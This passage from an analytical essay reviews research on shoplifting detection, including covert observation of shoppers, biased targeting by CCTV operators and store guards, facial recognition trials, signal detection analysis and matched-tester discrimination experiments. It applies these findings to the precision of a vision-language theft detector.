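Suppose two groups of 1,000 shoppers each contain 20 thieves. Observers follow 100 people from the first group, only those who behave very oddly, and 10 of them steal. They follow 300 from the second group, many of them only because they look like the observers' idea of a thief, and 12 steal. The groups steal equally often, but the theft rate among those followed is 10% in the first and 4% in the second. The bias in whom observers follow therefore makes the second group look more honest if we compare theft rates, but more criminal if we count the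 thieves caught.

So the equal theft rates for Black and white shoppers in 2004 depend partly on how well the statistical correction worked. They are weaker evidence than a random sample would have given, but better evidence than arrest files, because the researchers also recorded the people they followed who didn't steal.

Dabney and colleagues concluded that attempts to train police and others out of implicit stereotyping would most likely be ineffective. The study's design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Trained observers over-selected young non-white men, but they might have done worse without training. It's also possible that some behaviour on the form, such as wandering about with others, was more common among teenagers, in which case a fair observer would also have followed more of them. Distinguishing observer bias from a real difference in behaviour would require knowing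 how the unfollowed shoppers behaved. The researchers did check that different people coded the observations in the same way, but people who share a stereotype can also agree with each other. They called for larger samples and a more tightly controlled experiment.

The study shows that observers who were told to rely on behaviour did not watch shoppers even-handedly, although they had no stock to protect and knew they were supposed to ignore race. Shop guards usually work from vaguer lists of what to look for, and no one compares the people they follow with the people who came in.

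*Phase I Assessment of Shoplifting and Employee Theft Programs* (Rosenbaum, Baumer and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Department of Justice, describes a project in which student observers moved between the four busiest entrances of an American department store and followed one shopper from each. Of the 262 people they followed, 40% were Black and 55% white, compared with 46% and 49% in a separate count of people coming through the same doors. The students did not over-select Black shoppers, probably because they had no say in whom they followed.

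### How many thefts observers miss

Rosenbaum and colleagues also tested how good their observers were, which the other researchers hadn't done. They sent in ten confederates to steal goods while the student teams followed them. The students had about 12 hours of instruction and practice, and most worked in pairs of a man and a woman. The students graded each report as "certain" if they had seen the person conceal something, "highly probable" if goods had gone but they hadn't seen how, and "possible" if they only thought the person had stolen something.

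The researchers then divided the share of real shoppers whom the teams reported by the share of staged thefts that the teams had caught:

| Reports included | Staged thefts noticed, of 24 | Recall | Real shoppers reported | Adjusted theft rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 7 | 29% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Certain or highly probable | 11 | 46% | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Certain, highly probable or possible | 13 | 54% | 5.4% | 9.9% |

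They preferred the middle row, so they estimated that about 7.8% of customers stole something. Adjusting for missed thefts is sound, since if observers see only half of what happens, the true rate is about twice what they report. But the 7.8% estimate is much less certain. With only 24 staged thefts, recall at the middle level could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 65%, which alone would put the adjusted rate between about 5.5% and 13%.

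The adjustment also assumes that the teams never accused an honest person. All the confederates were thieves, so the experiment had no way to measure the observers' false positive rate. Write *o* for the share of shoppers reported, *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then *o* = *r·b* + *f*·(1−*b*), which rearranges to

b = (o − f) / (r − f)

With *f* at zero, this gives the researchers' 7.8%. The base rate falls to 5.8% if the teams wrongly suspected one honest shopper in 100, and to 3.6% if they wrongly suspected two. Such mistakes seem most likely in "highly probable" reports, because a missing item may be on another shelf. The lip balm shopper described earlier would have been a good test of the students.

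The researchers had meant the student observers and the confederates to be unaware of each other, but the students' teacher had told them about the staged thefts. The students identified over half the confederates at some point, and the confederates knew that someone was following them. The students may therefore have watched harder than usual, and the confederates may have been more careful. Rosenbaum and colleagues couldn't tell how far these effects cancelled out, though they thought the students had rarely identified a confederate before the theft.

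Buckle and Farrington had no such check on their observers. If the English observers missed the same share of thefts as the American students, the combined rate of about 1.5% from their two stores would rise to a little over 3%.

### What the staff missed

The confederates also tested the store's staff. In 30 trips over four weeks they took 36 items worth $1,178.67, and no employee ever challenged them. They weren't experts, and most had no experience of stealing. One picked up a portable television from a display in full view of several sales staff and carried it, uncovered, through six floors to the exit. Another, with a backgammon set under his coat, stopped to ask a security guard several questions. Someone else carried tagged goods past the alarm terminals, and no one reacted. The students were also certain they had seen six real customers stealing, and security didn't approach any of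 them.

Several security staff did follow someone they took for a shoplifter, a male student who was himself following a shopper. Employees came up to ask whether he needed help, but they never stopped him. He showed many of the behaviors on the cue lists, such as hanging around without buying, watching other people and moving when they moved. The guards were right to notice his unusual conduct but wrong about the reason for it. The people who were stealing did nothing to attract their attention.

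Blankenburg tried a similar experiment in 32 supermarkets in Freiburg, with the management's consent but without the staff's knowledge. His "thief" put one item in the shop's basket, slipped a pound of coffee or a large can into his own bag, added another item to the basket, paid for the two in the basket and left. An observer took notes nearby. Department store managers had guessed that shops detect about 10% of thefts, and Blankenburg had planned on a few arrests so that he could study what followed. His assistants completed 39 thefts without an arrest and abandoned a fortieth because the thief felt too closely watched. If the chance of detection had been 10%, the probability of completing 39 thefts undetected would have been under 2%.

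In one shop the thief paid and then said he hadn't got a receipt. The cashier moved the stolen coffee aside to look for it in his bag. Blankenburg argues that good salespeople are polite and helpful, which makes them poor detectives. He may well be right, but his interviews suggest that staff also see more than they act on. Of 21 saleswomen, 18 had noticed shoppers putting goods away without paying, and some noticed it almost every day. When they weren't sure what they had seen, they only resolved to watch that person more closely next time. Eleven of the 32 shops had reported no shoplifters in 15 months.

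A detection rate of zero in an experiment like this therefore covers both thefts that nobody saw and thefts that somebody saw and let pass. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from a shop's records, because those records omit both skilful thefts and thefts by people whom staff preferred not to confront.

Customers also let thefts go unreported. Blankenburg had his thief steal conspicuously beside women shoppers, and an observer later interviewed 14 of them. Eleven said they would report a thief, but only two had done so. Dertke, Penner and Ulrich (1974), in *Observer's Reporting of Shoplifting as a Function of Thief's Race and Sex*, staged thefts in clear view of 240 white shoppers, who reported or confirmed the theft more often when the thief was Black. All the shoppers had the chance to see the same act, so the difference was that they were more willing to accuse a Black thief. The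 result is old and covers only white Americans, but it shows how a record of reported thefts could be accurate in every entry and still misrepresent who steals.

### Which base rate to use

The share of shoppers who steal largely determines how often an alert is right. Paza's developer measured a recall of 59.3% and a false positive rate of 7.2% on short test clips. The last column below applies those figures to the theft rates from the four shops, treating each shopper as one clip.

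| Shop | Researchers | Shoppers chosen | Number followed | Theft rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedford department store | Buckle and Farrington | At random | 502 | 1.2% | 9% |
| Peterborough department store | Buckle and Farrington | At random | 503 | 1.8% | 13% |
| American department store | Rosenbaum and colleagues | In rotation at four doors | 262 | 7.8% (adjusted) | 41% |
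| Atlanta drugstore | Dabney and colleagues | Those in concealing clothes, with random selection later compromised | 1,365 | 8.5% | 43% |

Most alerts would be wrong in all four shops, even with the highest estimate of how many shoppers steal. The English figures are probably the better guide to an ordinary shop's customers overall, though they are likely somewhat low because the observers must have missed some thefts. A vendor who quoted the Atlanta figure as the share of shoppers who steal would make any detector look several times more precise than it would be at the English rates.

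None of the four shops had self-checkouts, and the English and department-store observations date from more than 30 years ago. A supermarket today might have a higher or lower rate, and its manager can't find out from stock counts.

Following shoppers takes a lot of time, which helps to explain why the samples are so small. The 32 American students put in 864 hours of training and observation, or 3.3 hours for each shopper. Researchers would need to follow about 1,500 people from each group to reliably detect that one group steals at twice the rate of the other, say 3% against 1.5%. At the students' pace, that would take about 10,000 hours. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also considers the method ethically problematic. Police or security staff who saw a theft would have to apprehend the thief, and if researchers let the thief walk out, people might criticise the store or the police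 for allowing the study.

The data on race are also uncertain because observers judged it by eye, and in Atlanta they did so through a camera. Random mistakes would make real differences between groups look smaller. Mistakes that depended on what the shopper was doing could create false differences, for example if an observer who was unsure of someone's race became surer after seeing a theft.

Observers also see some kinds of theft much better than others. The American students weren't allowed to watch inside fitting rooms, so they counted the garments that went in and came out, and they noticed only one of the three staged thefts there. Cameras have blind spots too. A behavioural profile built from observed thefts therefore describes the thieves who were seen, and may fit practised ones badly. Blankenburg's assistant blushed and moved hectically on his first days of stealing coffee, and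 was worn out after three attempts. Within a few days most of these signs had gone. He had learned to stand among other customers instead of hiding in corners, and when he thought someone might be watching, he went over and asked for help.

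## Studies of camera operators and store guards at work

The covert observers in Peterborough and Atlanta followed shoppers, but other researchers have sat in control rooms with camera operators and noted whom the operators followed and why. Their notes include people who turned out to have done nothing and so never appear in a shop's files. The largest study took place in British town centres, and researchers later used its method in shopping malls and a department store.

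### Three British control rooms

In *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong report that an observer shadowed 25 camera operators for 592 hours at three sites from May 1995 to April 1996. They call the sites Metro City, the commercial centre of a large city; County Town, centred on the market square of an affluent town; and Inner City, a run-down high street in a poor, ethnically diverse borough. The observer logged a "targeted surveillance" whenever an operator followed a person or group for more than a minute, or when someone outside the control room, such as a store detective, asked for surveillance.

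He logged 888 of them, and in 711 he could note the age, sex and race of the main person. Of these people, 93% were male, 31% were Black and 39% were teenagers, who made up less than 20% of the local population. The racial mix differed so much between sites that an overall comparison would mislead, but Norris and Armstrong gave separate estimates by site in a 1999 book. According to *UK*, a review of the book by the civil liberties group Statewatch, operators were about two and a half times as likely to target Black people as white people in County Town, and over one and a half times as likely in Inner City, after allowing for each group's share of the people using the area.

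Those ratios depend on an estimate of who was on the street. If young Black people spent more time in the town centre than the estimate assumed, even an operator who chose at random would have picked more of them. Norris and Armstrong's second measure avoids this problem because it compares only the people whom operators followed. For each surveillance, the observer recorded whether the operator had any explicit ground for it. He interpreted this generously, counting as "crime related" anyone the operator recognised as a shoplifter, and even a youth crouching beside a car who was probably tying his shoelaces. He used "no obvious reason" only when he could find neither suspicious conduct nor a known offender.

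By this measure 30% of surveillances concerned crime and 22% disorder, while the largest group, 36%, had no obvious reason. The share differed greatly between groups:

| People followed | No obvious reason | Compared with | No obvious reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 68% | White people | 35% |
| Teenagers | 65% | People over 30 | 21% |
| Men | 47% | Women | 16% |

(Weighted by their numbers, the figures for men and women average about 45%, which is more than the overall 36%, apparently because they leave out the surveillances in which the observer could not identify a person.)

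As a rough calculation, suppose that, for equal numbers of passers-by, County Town's operators followed 100 white people and 250 Black people. If the percentages for all three sites also held there, the operators had an explicit ground for following 65 of the white people and 80 of the Black people. The ratio of Black to white people followed would then be 2.5 overall but about 1.2 among those followed on explicit grounds, so most of the extra attention to Black people would have come from surveillances with no stated basis.

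Operators also watched Black people for longer. Three in ten surveillances of Black people lasted nine minutes or more, compared with one in nine for white people. Someone on screen for longer has more time to do something that looks wrong.

Women made up only 7% of the main targets, and a third of the surveillances of women began when store detectives reported a known shoplifter. Of those that operators began themselves, 15% were voyeuristic and had nothing to do with suspicion.

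### The working rules

Operators had little guidance on what suspicious behaviour was. Norris and Armstrong quote an earlier study of training, which found that managers treated the matter as self-evident or common sense. Norris (1997), in *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, inferred seven working rules from what operators said and did. (A 1998 summary, Norris and Armstrong's *The suspicious eye*, gives the number as eight but describes the same rules.) The last column of the table below shows how each rule can make belonging to a group look like a sign of risk.

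| What the rule relies on | Whom operators picked out | How a social category becomes a sign of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotypes | Young men, especially Black or apparently poor ones | The operator assumes that the group offends more, so membership is enough |
| Conduct | People who were disorderly, running or loitering | Teenagers with little money often meet friends in the street, which looks like loitering |
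| Personal knowledge | People with a known record | Groups that staff have watched most supply most of the known faces |
| Time and place | People who seemed out of place for the hour or setting | The operator decides who belongs there, so a Black man in a mostly white town centre stands out |
| The street's commercial image | Drunks, beggars, homeless people and street traders | Visible poverty counts as a threat to trade |
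| Ease with the surroundings | People who looked lost or turned back suddenly | Newcomers and anxious people look as if they are planning something |
| Attitude to the cameras | People who gestured at a camera or seemed to hide their faces | Hoods and caps that are fashionable among the young look like disguises |

Operators combined the rules. They had far too many young men to choose from, so they used clothes, time and place to narrow the choice. One followed a couple across a car park at three in the morning because the man had his hood up when it wasn't raining, although it was bitterly cold. Operators also believed they could recognise a "scrote", a slang insult for a petty delinquent, by his walk. The signs included both a straight back with the head up and a shuffle with the head down, so nearly any walk could qualify, as with the opposite cues on the shoplifting lists.

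In another case, two operators watched two young men exchange a piece of paper and a handshake. They suspected a drug deal and followed one of the men, who was Black and carrying a bag, to a menswear shop, where they trained a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods. When they zoomed in, they saw that he was an employee serving customers.

Operators sometimes stayed suspicious after seeing nothing wrong. One followed four boys aged about 10 to 12 into a toy shop, kept two cameras on them, then searched their clothes on screen for bulges as they walked on. He found none, but told his colleague, "They're definitely up to no good." Honest shoppers can't disprove this kind of suspicion by behaving honestly, and the operator learns nothing from being wrong.

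Prejudice among individual operators explains only part of this. A minority used racist language without much protest from colleagues, but Black operators also targeted young Black people, usually with less hostility. Policy also affected whom operators watched. In Inner City, a police officer told both shifts that Black youths were the priority target. In Metro City, the police didn't want operators to pursue traffic offences because this would spoil the good feeling the cameras were meant to create among visitors. As a result of this policy, older and richer offenders got less attention.

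### Whether the suspicions were right

An experienced operator might say that he notices things he can't put into words, which an outsider would wrongly record as "no obvious reason". If so, his hunches should lead to offenders. Operators sent someone to the scene 45 times in 888 surveillances, and police made arrests in 12 incidents, seven of them fights and three thefts. Teenagers made up 39% of the people targeted but 18% of those arrested, and Black people made up 32% of those targeted but 9% of those arrested. Norris and Armstrong took this as evidence that offending did not justify the targeting.

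The arrests are too few to be strong evidence. The percentages fit a total of 11 people with recorded details, one of them Black. If Black people made up 32% of those arrested in the long run, a group of 11 would still include one or none about 9% of the time. The sites also differed. Inner City, where the police had made Black youths the priority, produced three deployments and no arrests, because its operators had poor links with the police and hesitated to call them even with clear evidence. A Black teenager on camera there was very unlikely to be arrested whatever he did. Norris also judged that the tapes held enough evidence for an arrest in 21 cases, so arrests depended heavily on how the police responded.

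Most of the other people the operators watched walked out of view without being stopped or searched. This kind of observation shows whom operators select, but it doesn't show how many of those people were guilty or how many offenders the operators ignored. It supports the charge of unequal watching much better than any claim about the accuracy of hunches.

The observer's presence may have changed what operators did, probably by making them more careful, though some were keen to show off their work. They made racist remarks in front of him, so it seems unlikely that they were acting more fairly than usual.

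The study is also 30 years old, and no one seems to have repeated the count in the same kind of British control room. *Behind the Camera* (2020) traces changes at one in northern England from 1996 to 2019, but it does so through interviews with operators, which can't show whom they follow. The closest thing to a replication is URBANEYE, a European project that covered shops and whose researchers spent 524 hours in 12 control rooms. In the European Commission's *On the Threshold to Urban Panopticon* (2004), the team called its findings theses, not final conclusions, because the sites were not a representative sample.

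### What a mall wants from its cameras

Norris and McCahill (2006), in *CCTV*, describe 120 hours in the control room of a shopping mall in south London, with 14 cameras and ten guards who took turns at the desk. They saw 84 targeted surveillances, counting any that lasted 30 seconds or more. Operators started only 29 of these themselves. One guard, called Harry in the study, started 22 of the 29, although he sat at the desk only during the main operator's breaks. The main operator, who covered 13 of the 15 shifts, started four and spent much of the day reading the racing pages. A shopper's chance of coming under suspicion therefore depended largely on which guard was at the desk.

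Harry often chose where to point a camera by thinking about which goods people steal. He pointed one at a clothes shop because people steal expensive coats in autumn, and at a chemist's because people steal sandwiches at lunchtime. He still had to choose which customer to follow, but he could search this way without a theory about which groups steal. On another day he saw someone he took for a known shoplifter and didn't bother to follow him.

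The mall's managers wanted security to do more than prevent theft. Their marketing executive divided visitors by social class and complained that poorer residents drove out affluent ones by being loud and aggressive. The executive saw security and cameras as the only remedy. An operator said that guards threw people out if they looked really scruffy or were drunk. In a mall in west London, managers passed the names of banned people from shift to shift, and guards memorized this watchlist. In an earlier study of a northern English mall, McCahill found that when a guard went out to teenagers, they were ejected about half the time.

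Those decisions are about who is likely to spend money and who is likely to put off other customers. Ejecting a homeless man may protect a mall's income even if he has never stolen anything, and a guard who does it hasn't made a mistake by the mall's standards. But the record of the ejection can look like a record of suspected crime.

### A department store and a mall compared

Sætnan, Lomell and Wiecek (2004), in *Controlling CCTV in Public Spaces*, used nearly the same method in four control rooms in Oslo and Copenhagen. Two of them served shoppers, with very different results:

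| | Copenhagen department store | Oslo shopping mall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of observation | 38 | 21 |
| Targeted surveillances | 68 | 61 |
| Reason: theft from a shop | 87% | 15% |
| No obvious reason | 4% | 48% |
| Main person looked scruffy | 6% | 54% |
| Main person from an ethnic minority | 32% | 22% |
| Staff sent to the scene | 18% | 69% |
| Ejections, as a share of those deployments | None | 36%, with 41% of outcomes unknown |

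The department store's operators worked for the store itself, which owned the goods and wanted the customers' business. They had police training or years of experience as store detectives. They could see the shelves, and they avoided intervening until they could document a crime. When a uniformed guard radioed about a shabby man at the entrance, the operator recognised the man as an alcoholic on his way to buy something in the food and wine section, and stopped watching.

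The mall's owners rented out space and wanted to keep a high-class image. Their cameras couldn't show what happened inside the shops, so operators couldn't apply an act-based rule to shoplifting. Operators also had to respond to alarm buttons in the shops, which young assistants working alone often pressed when someone who frightened them came in. Guards learned to remove such people before anyone pressed the button. One operator thought drug users should in principle be free to buy groceries there, yet he sent a guard to a convenience store as soon as he saw one inside.

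Race may have influenced who was watched at the Copenhagen store, even though its operators were looking for theft. People from ethnic minorities made up 32% of its targets, the highest share of the four sites. One operator was troubled that most of the previous day's targets had been dark-skinned and wondered whether the guards' tips were responsible. The researchers found that guards' tips did involve a higher percentage of dark-skinned people than the operators' own choices. They didn't know the ethnic mix of the store's customers, so the 32% figure alone can't establish over-selection.

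Even these skilled operators rarely confirmed a theft. At the store, the researchers saw roughly 60 surveillances for suspected theft and two arrests. Some of the other people may have stolen unseen, and one left behind a large unpaid item after a guard offered to hold it at the till. But most had probably done nothing wrong, and the suspicion did them little harm because staff dropped it quietly. In the mall, guards usually went to the person on weaker suspicion.

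The two sites differed in staff, cameras, neighbourhood and commercial aims, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Sætnan and colleagues treated their explanations as hypotheses. Heidi Mork Lomell's *Targeting the Unwanted*, a longer study that drew on three years of field observation in Oslo control rooms, supports part of their account. Norris and McCahill report her finding that operators in a mall there responded more to an unkempt appearance than to criminal behaviour.

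### Discretion after a computer match

Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, watched officers use live face recognition for more than 85 hours across two police trials, one in South Wales and one in London. They found that officers still made many of the decisions, even though the technology seems to remove the operator's main difficulty, choosing among strangers.

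Officers first decided whom to put on the watchlist. In South Wales they enrolled some people whom intelligence units suspected of picking pockets at concerts, and in Soho they tried to enrol local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour. Fussey and colleagues call this bureaucratic suspicion, which rests on a person's file rather than on evidence about a particular crime. It resembles the working rule about known faces, except that the software can check every passer-by.

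Officers also decided where to put the cameras. The police justified a trial in Stratford by the area's rates of violence and robbery, but placed the equipment at a shopping mall almost half a mile from the worst spot, partly because it was easier to install there. Officers then set the threshold, the similarity score (from 0 to 1) at which the software sends an alert. South Wales Police raised theirs to 0.59 from the supplier's recommended 0.55 to cut false alerts, accepting that they would miss more people who were on the list. The London police kept theirs at 0.55.

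Finally, officers had to judge each alert. The six London deployments between June 2018 and February 2019 produced 43 alerts. Officers considered 27 credible, and identity checks confirmed nine of those. The other 18 weren't all mistakes, since officers lost some people in the crowd. Still, human review is a weak safeguard if it accepts 63% of alerts and only a third of those prove correct.

At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, by contrast, officers accepted only 78 of 2,632 alerts. Many of the watchlist photographs there were poor, so the alerts were probably worse and easier to reject. In London, boredom may have made officers more likely to accept alerts, because hours passed with almost none and a rare one gave them something to do. Officers also heard in briefings before two of the London trials that the system was close to infallible. Whenever two London operators disagreed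 about an alert, they decided to intervene.

During training, South Wales Police told operators to ignore the similarity scores and compare the faces, but operators often read the scores aloud. In London, operators sometimes accepted a match because its score was high. In Leicester Square, an officer whose radio had failed ran after a man across most of the square. The researcher later compared the two photographs and found that the men's eyes were different colours and that only the man on the watchlist had moles.

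## Experiments on judging intent from behaviour and appearance

Nobody could check how often the camera operators' hunches were right, because no one learned what most of the people they followed had been doing. Psychologists avoid this problem by showing observers footage for which the researchers already know the outcome.

### Seeing a theft coming

In *Who's the Thief?*, Koller, Wetter and Hofer (2015) showed 315 people security footage of only the minutes before real thefts at an international airport. The viewers were students, police recruits, inexperienced and experienced police officers, and criminal investigators. Fradera (2016), in *Trained police can spot bag thieves before they commit a crime*, reports that each of the 12 clips showed one to three thieves among 20 to 100 innocent people, and that the researchers split each clip into three phases of roughly one to two and a half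 minutes. After each phase, a viewer could name up to three suspects.

Everyone did better in the later phases. After the first phase, only the police officers and investigators did better than chance. The students named too few people, while the recruits accused innocent people at a high rate throughout. The investigators scored best. Koller and colleagues attributed this to the investigators' knowledge of how thieves work, and concluded that other people could also learn to recognise thieves early.

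So some people can sometimes see a theft coming, but doing better than chance doesn't make them accurate. A random pick would be right 1% of the time in a clip with one thief and 100 bystanders, and 13% of the time in a clip with three thieves and 20 bystanders. A viewer could do several times better than that and still be wrong about most of the people they named. Every clip also contained a thief, whereas a guard who followed 50 random customers in the English department stores, where about 1.5% stole, would have had a nearly even chance of following no thieves. The claim about teaching goes further than the evidence, because the researchers trained nobody and compared groups that already differed in age, career and probably interest.

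According to Fradera, the researchers think thieves stand out because they are tense and trying to look normal, while other people just are normal. This may hold for travellers in an airport, but a shopper who has been followed before is also trying to look normal. He may keep his hands out of his pockets and avoid eye contact with the guard, a behaviour on some of the cue lists.

Other experiments found no benefit from experience. Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues' *What happens next?* (2004) tested 50 professional and 50 untrained observers on 100 street scenes from British towns. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, 18 closely resembled those but led to nothing, and 64 were ordinary. The observers rated how likely each scene was to end in trouble, and both groups could tell the difference, mainly from gestures and body position. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's *Predicting criminal incidents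 on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* reports that the camera operators correctly classified 69.5% of the crime scenes and their matches, against 72% for the students. The professionals were mostly men, and a follow-up experiment did not settle whether women are better at the task, so a sex difference could have hidden some effect of experience.

Grant and Williams (2011), in *Importance of Perceiving Social Contexts When Predicting Crime and Antisocial Behaviour*, showed 12 camera operators and 12 novices 24 short scenes, half of which led to an antisocial act. The operators predicted the outcome correctly 55.5% of the time and the novices 46.5%, where chance would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant. Eye tracking showed that accurate viewers looked longer at the heads of people who were alone and at the bodies of people who were interacting. According to The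 Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Grant and Williams thought that looking at the heads of people who were alone might help a viewer notice a lone person staring at others.

These results conflict with the airport study less than they seem to. A fight usually builds up in plain view, so a student may read the signs as well as a professional, while a thief tries to hide them. The airport investigators also specialised in crime and had minutes to watch, whereas Troscianko's clips lasted 15 seconds. If experience helps mainly with theft and over longer stretches, it should help a guard who follows a shopper around the store more than an operator who glances at a screen.

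Security staff might also try to make intentions more visible. Van Wijngaarden, van der Kleij and colleagues (2017), in *Telling friend from foe*, sent people along a set route on either a hostile or a harmless errand. Some of them met a security officer or heard a noise like police radio static. Observers judged intent more accurately when the walkers had met a strong cue of this kind while also doing a demanding mental task. Schenk (2018), in a student thesis also called *Telling friend from foe*, tried to replicate this and found no significant effect of the cue or the mental task. The signs that police officers and students relied on were faulty and contradictory, and participants who used more of the correct signs were no more accurate. A shop that posted a guard at the door in the hope that thieves would give themselves away would be relying on an effect that Schenk's replication did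 not find.

### Sharper eyes and quicker accusations

Crundall and Eyre-Jackson tested 30 police officers and 30 members of the public on 20 clips from Nottingham's street cameras. Ten clips stopped just before a real assault, theft or act of damage. The other ten showed the same or similar places, but no crime followed. For half the participants, the last frame stayed on screen for three seconds, while for the others the screen went black. The researchers expected a frozen frame to help novices by giving them time to find what an experienced viewer would already have seen.

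When choosing from four options, the police correctly identified the type of crime slightly more often than the public did (55.7% against 49.6%). They were no better overall at telling which clips led to crime, although there was marginal evidence (p = 0.078) of an advantage when the screen went black. The clearer difference was that the police were much more likely to predict a crime, whether or not one followed.

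Psychologists separate these two abilities with signal detection theory. Imagine that an observer gives every shopper a private suspicion score. The scores of honest shoppers form a bell curve, and those of thieves form a similar curve centred somewhat higher. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, so it measures how well the observer can tell thieves from honest people. The observer flags anyone whose score is above some cut-off. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive criterion means the observer is slow to accuse, and a negative one means quick. Both follow from recall (r) and the false positive rate (f):

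d′ = z(r) − z(f)

c = −½ · [z(r) + z(f)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The table applies this to four hypothetical guards who each judge 1,000 shoppers, 15 of them thieves. A guard with a sensitivity of 1 and a neutral criterion would get 69% right on a test in which half the clips preceded a crime, close to the scores in Troscianko's experiment.

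| Guard | d′ | c | Recall | False positive rate | Thieves flagged, of 15 | Honest shoppers flagged, of 985 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant | 1 | 1.5 | 16% | 2.3% | 2.4 | 22 | 10% |
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 10.4 | 304 | 3% |
| Suspicious | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 12.6 | 493 | 2.5% |
| Sharp-eyed | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 7.5 | 22 | 25% |

The suspicious guard flags about ten more thieves than the hesitant one, but also about 470 more honest shoppers. He flags people on weaker evidence but is no better at telling thieves from honest shoppers. The sharp-eyed guard flags three times as many thieves as the hesitant one without flagging any more honest shoppers. A manager who counted only the thieves caught would still rank the suspicious guard first.

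Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that police officers predict crime readily because they see so much of it, or because they have learned that missing a crime is worse than raising a false alarm. Either habit could be reasonable on the street but wrong in a shop, where a missed theft may mean losing only a lip balm. The best threshold for suspicion depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and what share of people are guilty, so a former officer who becomes a store detective may have to learn to be less suspicious.

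By the same measures, the vision-language model in Paza has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0.6 on its test clips. That sensitivity is higher than the human scores above, but Paza's clips showed the staged thefts themselves, while the human observers had to predict what would happen next.

A guard can also use different cut-offs for different people. Suppose a guard with a sensitivity of 1 is as strict as the hesitant guard with most shoppers but lowers his cut-off by half a standard deviation for young Black men. He will then flag 6.7% of the honest young Black men instead of 2.3%, and 31% of the thieves among them instead of 16%. Young Black men will therefore appear in his records to steal about twice as often as everyone else, even if they steal equally often. The Atlanta observers may have done this when they followed too many young non-white men despite their training.

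### The same request from different shoppers

To find out whether appearance moves the cut-off, researchers run matched tests in real shops.

Schreer, Smith and Thomas (2009), in *'Shopping While Black'*, sent testers posing as customers into high-end American stores. Each asked a salesperson to remove the security sensor from a pair of sunglasses so that the tester could try them on, which gave staff a reason to worry about theft. Staff agreed in every condition, but they stared at and followed Black testers more, particularly groups of Black men. A test that recorded only refusals would have missed this discrimination, which is also harder for a customer to prove than a refusal.

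Bourabain's *Kunt u mij helpen?* ("Can you help me?"), the largest of these store experiments, comprised 602 tests in 301 clothing shops in Flanders and Brussels. Pairs of testers of the same sex, one of Belgian and one of Maghrebi (North African) origin, asked the same assistant for help finding their size in a fairly expensive garment such as a coat or suit. Staff walked Maghrebi customers to the rack and checked the stockroom for them less often. They also stared at and followed Maghrebi men more than Belgian men, and greeted Maghrebi women least.

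The Maghrebi tester always went first, and the Belgian followed about 15 minutes later. By then the assistant might remember where the size was, or whether the stockroom had it, which could explain some of the difference in help. The order is less likely to explain the staring, because an assistant who heard the same question twice in 15 minutes had more reason to suspect the second customer. Alternating the order would have separated its effect from that of the tester's ethnicity.

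Following a customer can also be good service. In the expensive shops Bourabain studied, staff greeted customers and offered help more often, but they also stared and followed more. The staring at Maghrebi men is harder to interpret as attentiveness, since Maghrebi customers got less help. Bourabain found that discrimination was subtler in expensive shops and fell as prices rose, and suggested that it fell because staff on commission lose money when they put off a buyer. Schreer and colleagues nevertheless found unequal watching in high-end American stores. They didn't test cheaper stores, so both results could be right if the gap is smaller in expensive stores but still exists.

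An American experiment tested a decision closer to an accusation: whether to believe that a customer returning goods without a receipt came by them honestly. Such a customer is in much the same position as Maya at the door. Furth-Matzkin (2022), in *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts*, had 19 testers try to return more than 200 unworn items to 59 Chicago stores whose policies required a receipt. Staff offered an immediate refund, store credit or exchange to 74% of the white testers and 59% of the Black ones. When testers who had been refused asked for a manager, the gap widened, so referring the decision to a manager didn't correct it.

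The experiment doesn't show that staff thought the Black testers were thieves. The same gap could have appeared because staff cared less about keeping them as customers. There were only nine Black and ten white testers, so a few unusually persuasive people could also have affected the result, despite the shared script and similar clothes.

Ditlmann and Lagunes got a similar result in *The (Identification) Cards You Are Dealt* with shoppers who wanted to pay $10 by cheque. Salespeople asked Latino customers for identification more often than they asked matched Anglo customers. Asking for identification isn't a neutral precaution if staff do it mostly with one group.

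### The same theft by different thieves

In the 1970s, researchers staged thefts in front of customers and recorded who told the staff. These experiments tested bystanders instead of guards, but they come closer to measuring accusation than the service tests do. In 1973, Steffensmeier and Terry had accomplices steal in grocery stores and a discount department store, dressed either as hippies or conventionally. According to Deseran and Chung's summary in *Shoplifting, Appearance, and the Labeling Process* (1978), customers reported the thieves dressed as hippies significantly more often, while the thief's sex made no significant difference.

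In the experiment by Dertke and colleagues, white shoppers more often reported or confirmed thefts by Black thieves. The thieves were a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. If one person played each part, the shoppers may have reacted to someone's height or manner as well as to race. In Germany, Abele and Nowack (1976), in *Shoplifting Five Times a Day*, compared a sloppily dressed thief with an elegantly dressed one. Three quarters of the witnesses noticed the sloppy thief and warned the salesgirl, while mainly customers under 25 noticed the elegant one. Clothes may therefore affect whether people notice a theft as well as whether they report it.

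Deseran and Chung doubted that customers reported hippies because they thought worse of them. They showed 77 students one of four videos in which the same actress browsed in a bookshop, dressed as a hippie or conventionally, and either put a book in her bag or put it back. The students then rated her honesty, trustworthiness and similar qualities, with higher scores being worse:

| | Dressed as a hippie | Dressed conventionally |
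| --- | --- | --- |
| Stole the book | 5.16 | 4.97 |
| Put the book back | 3.45 | 2.75 |

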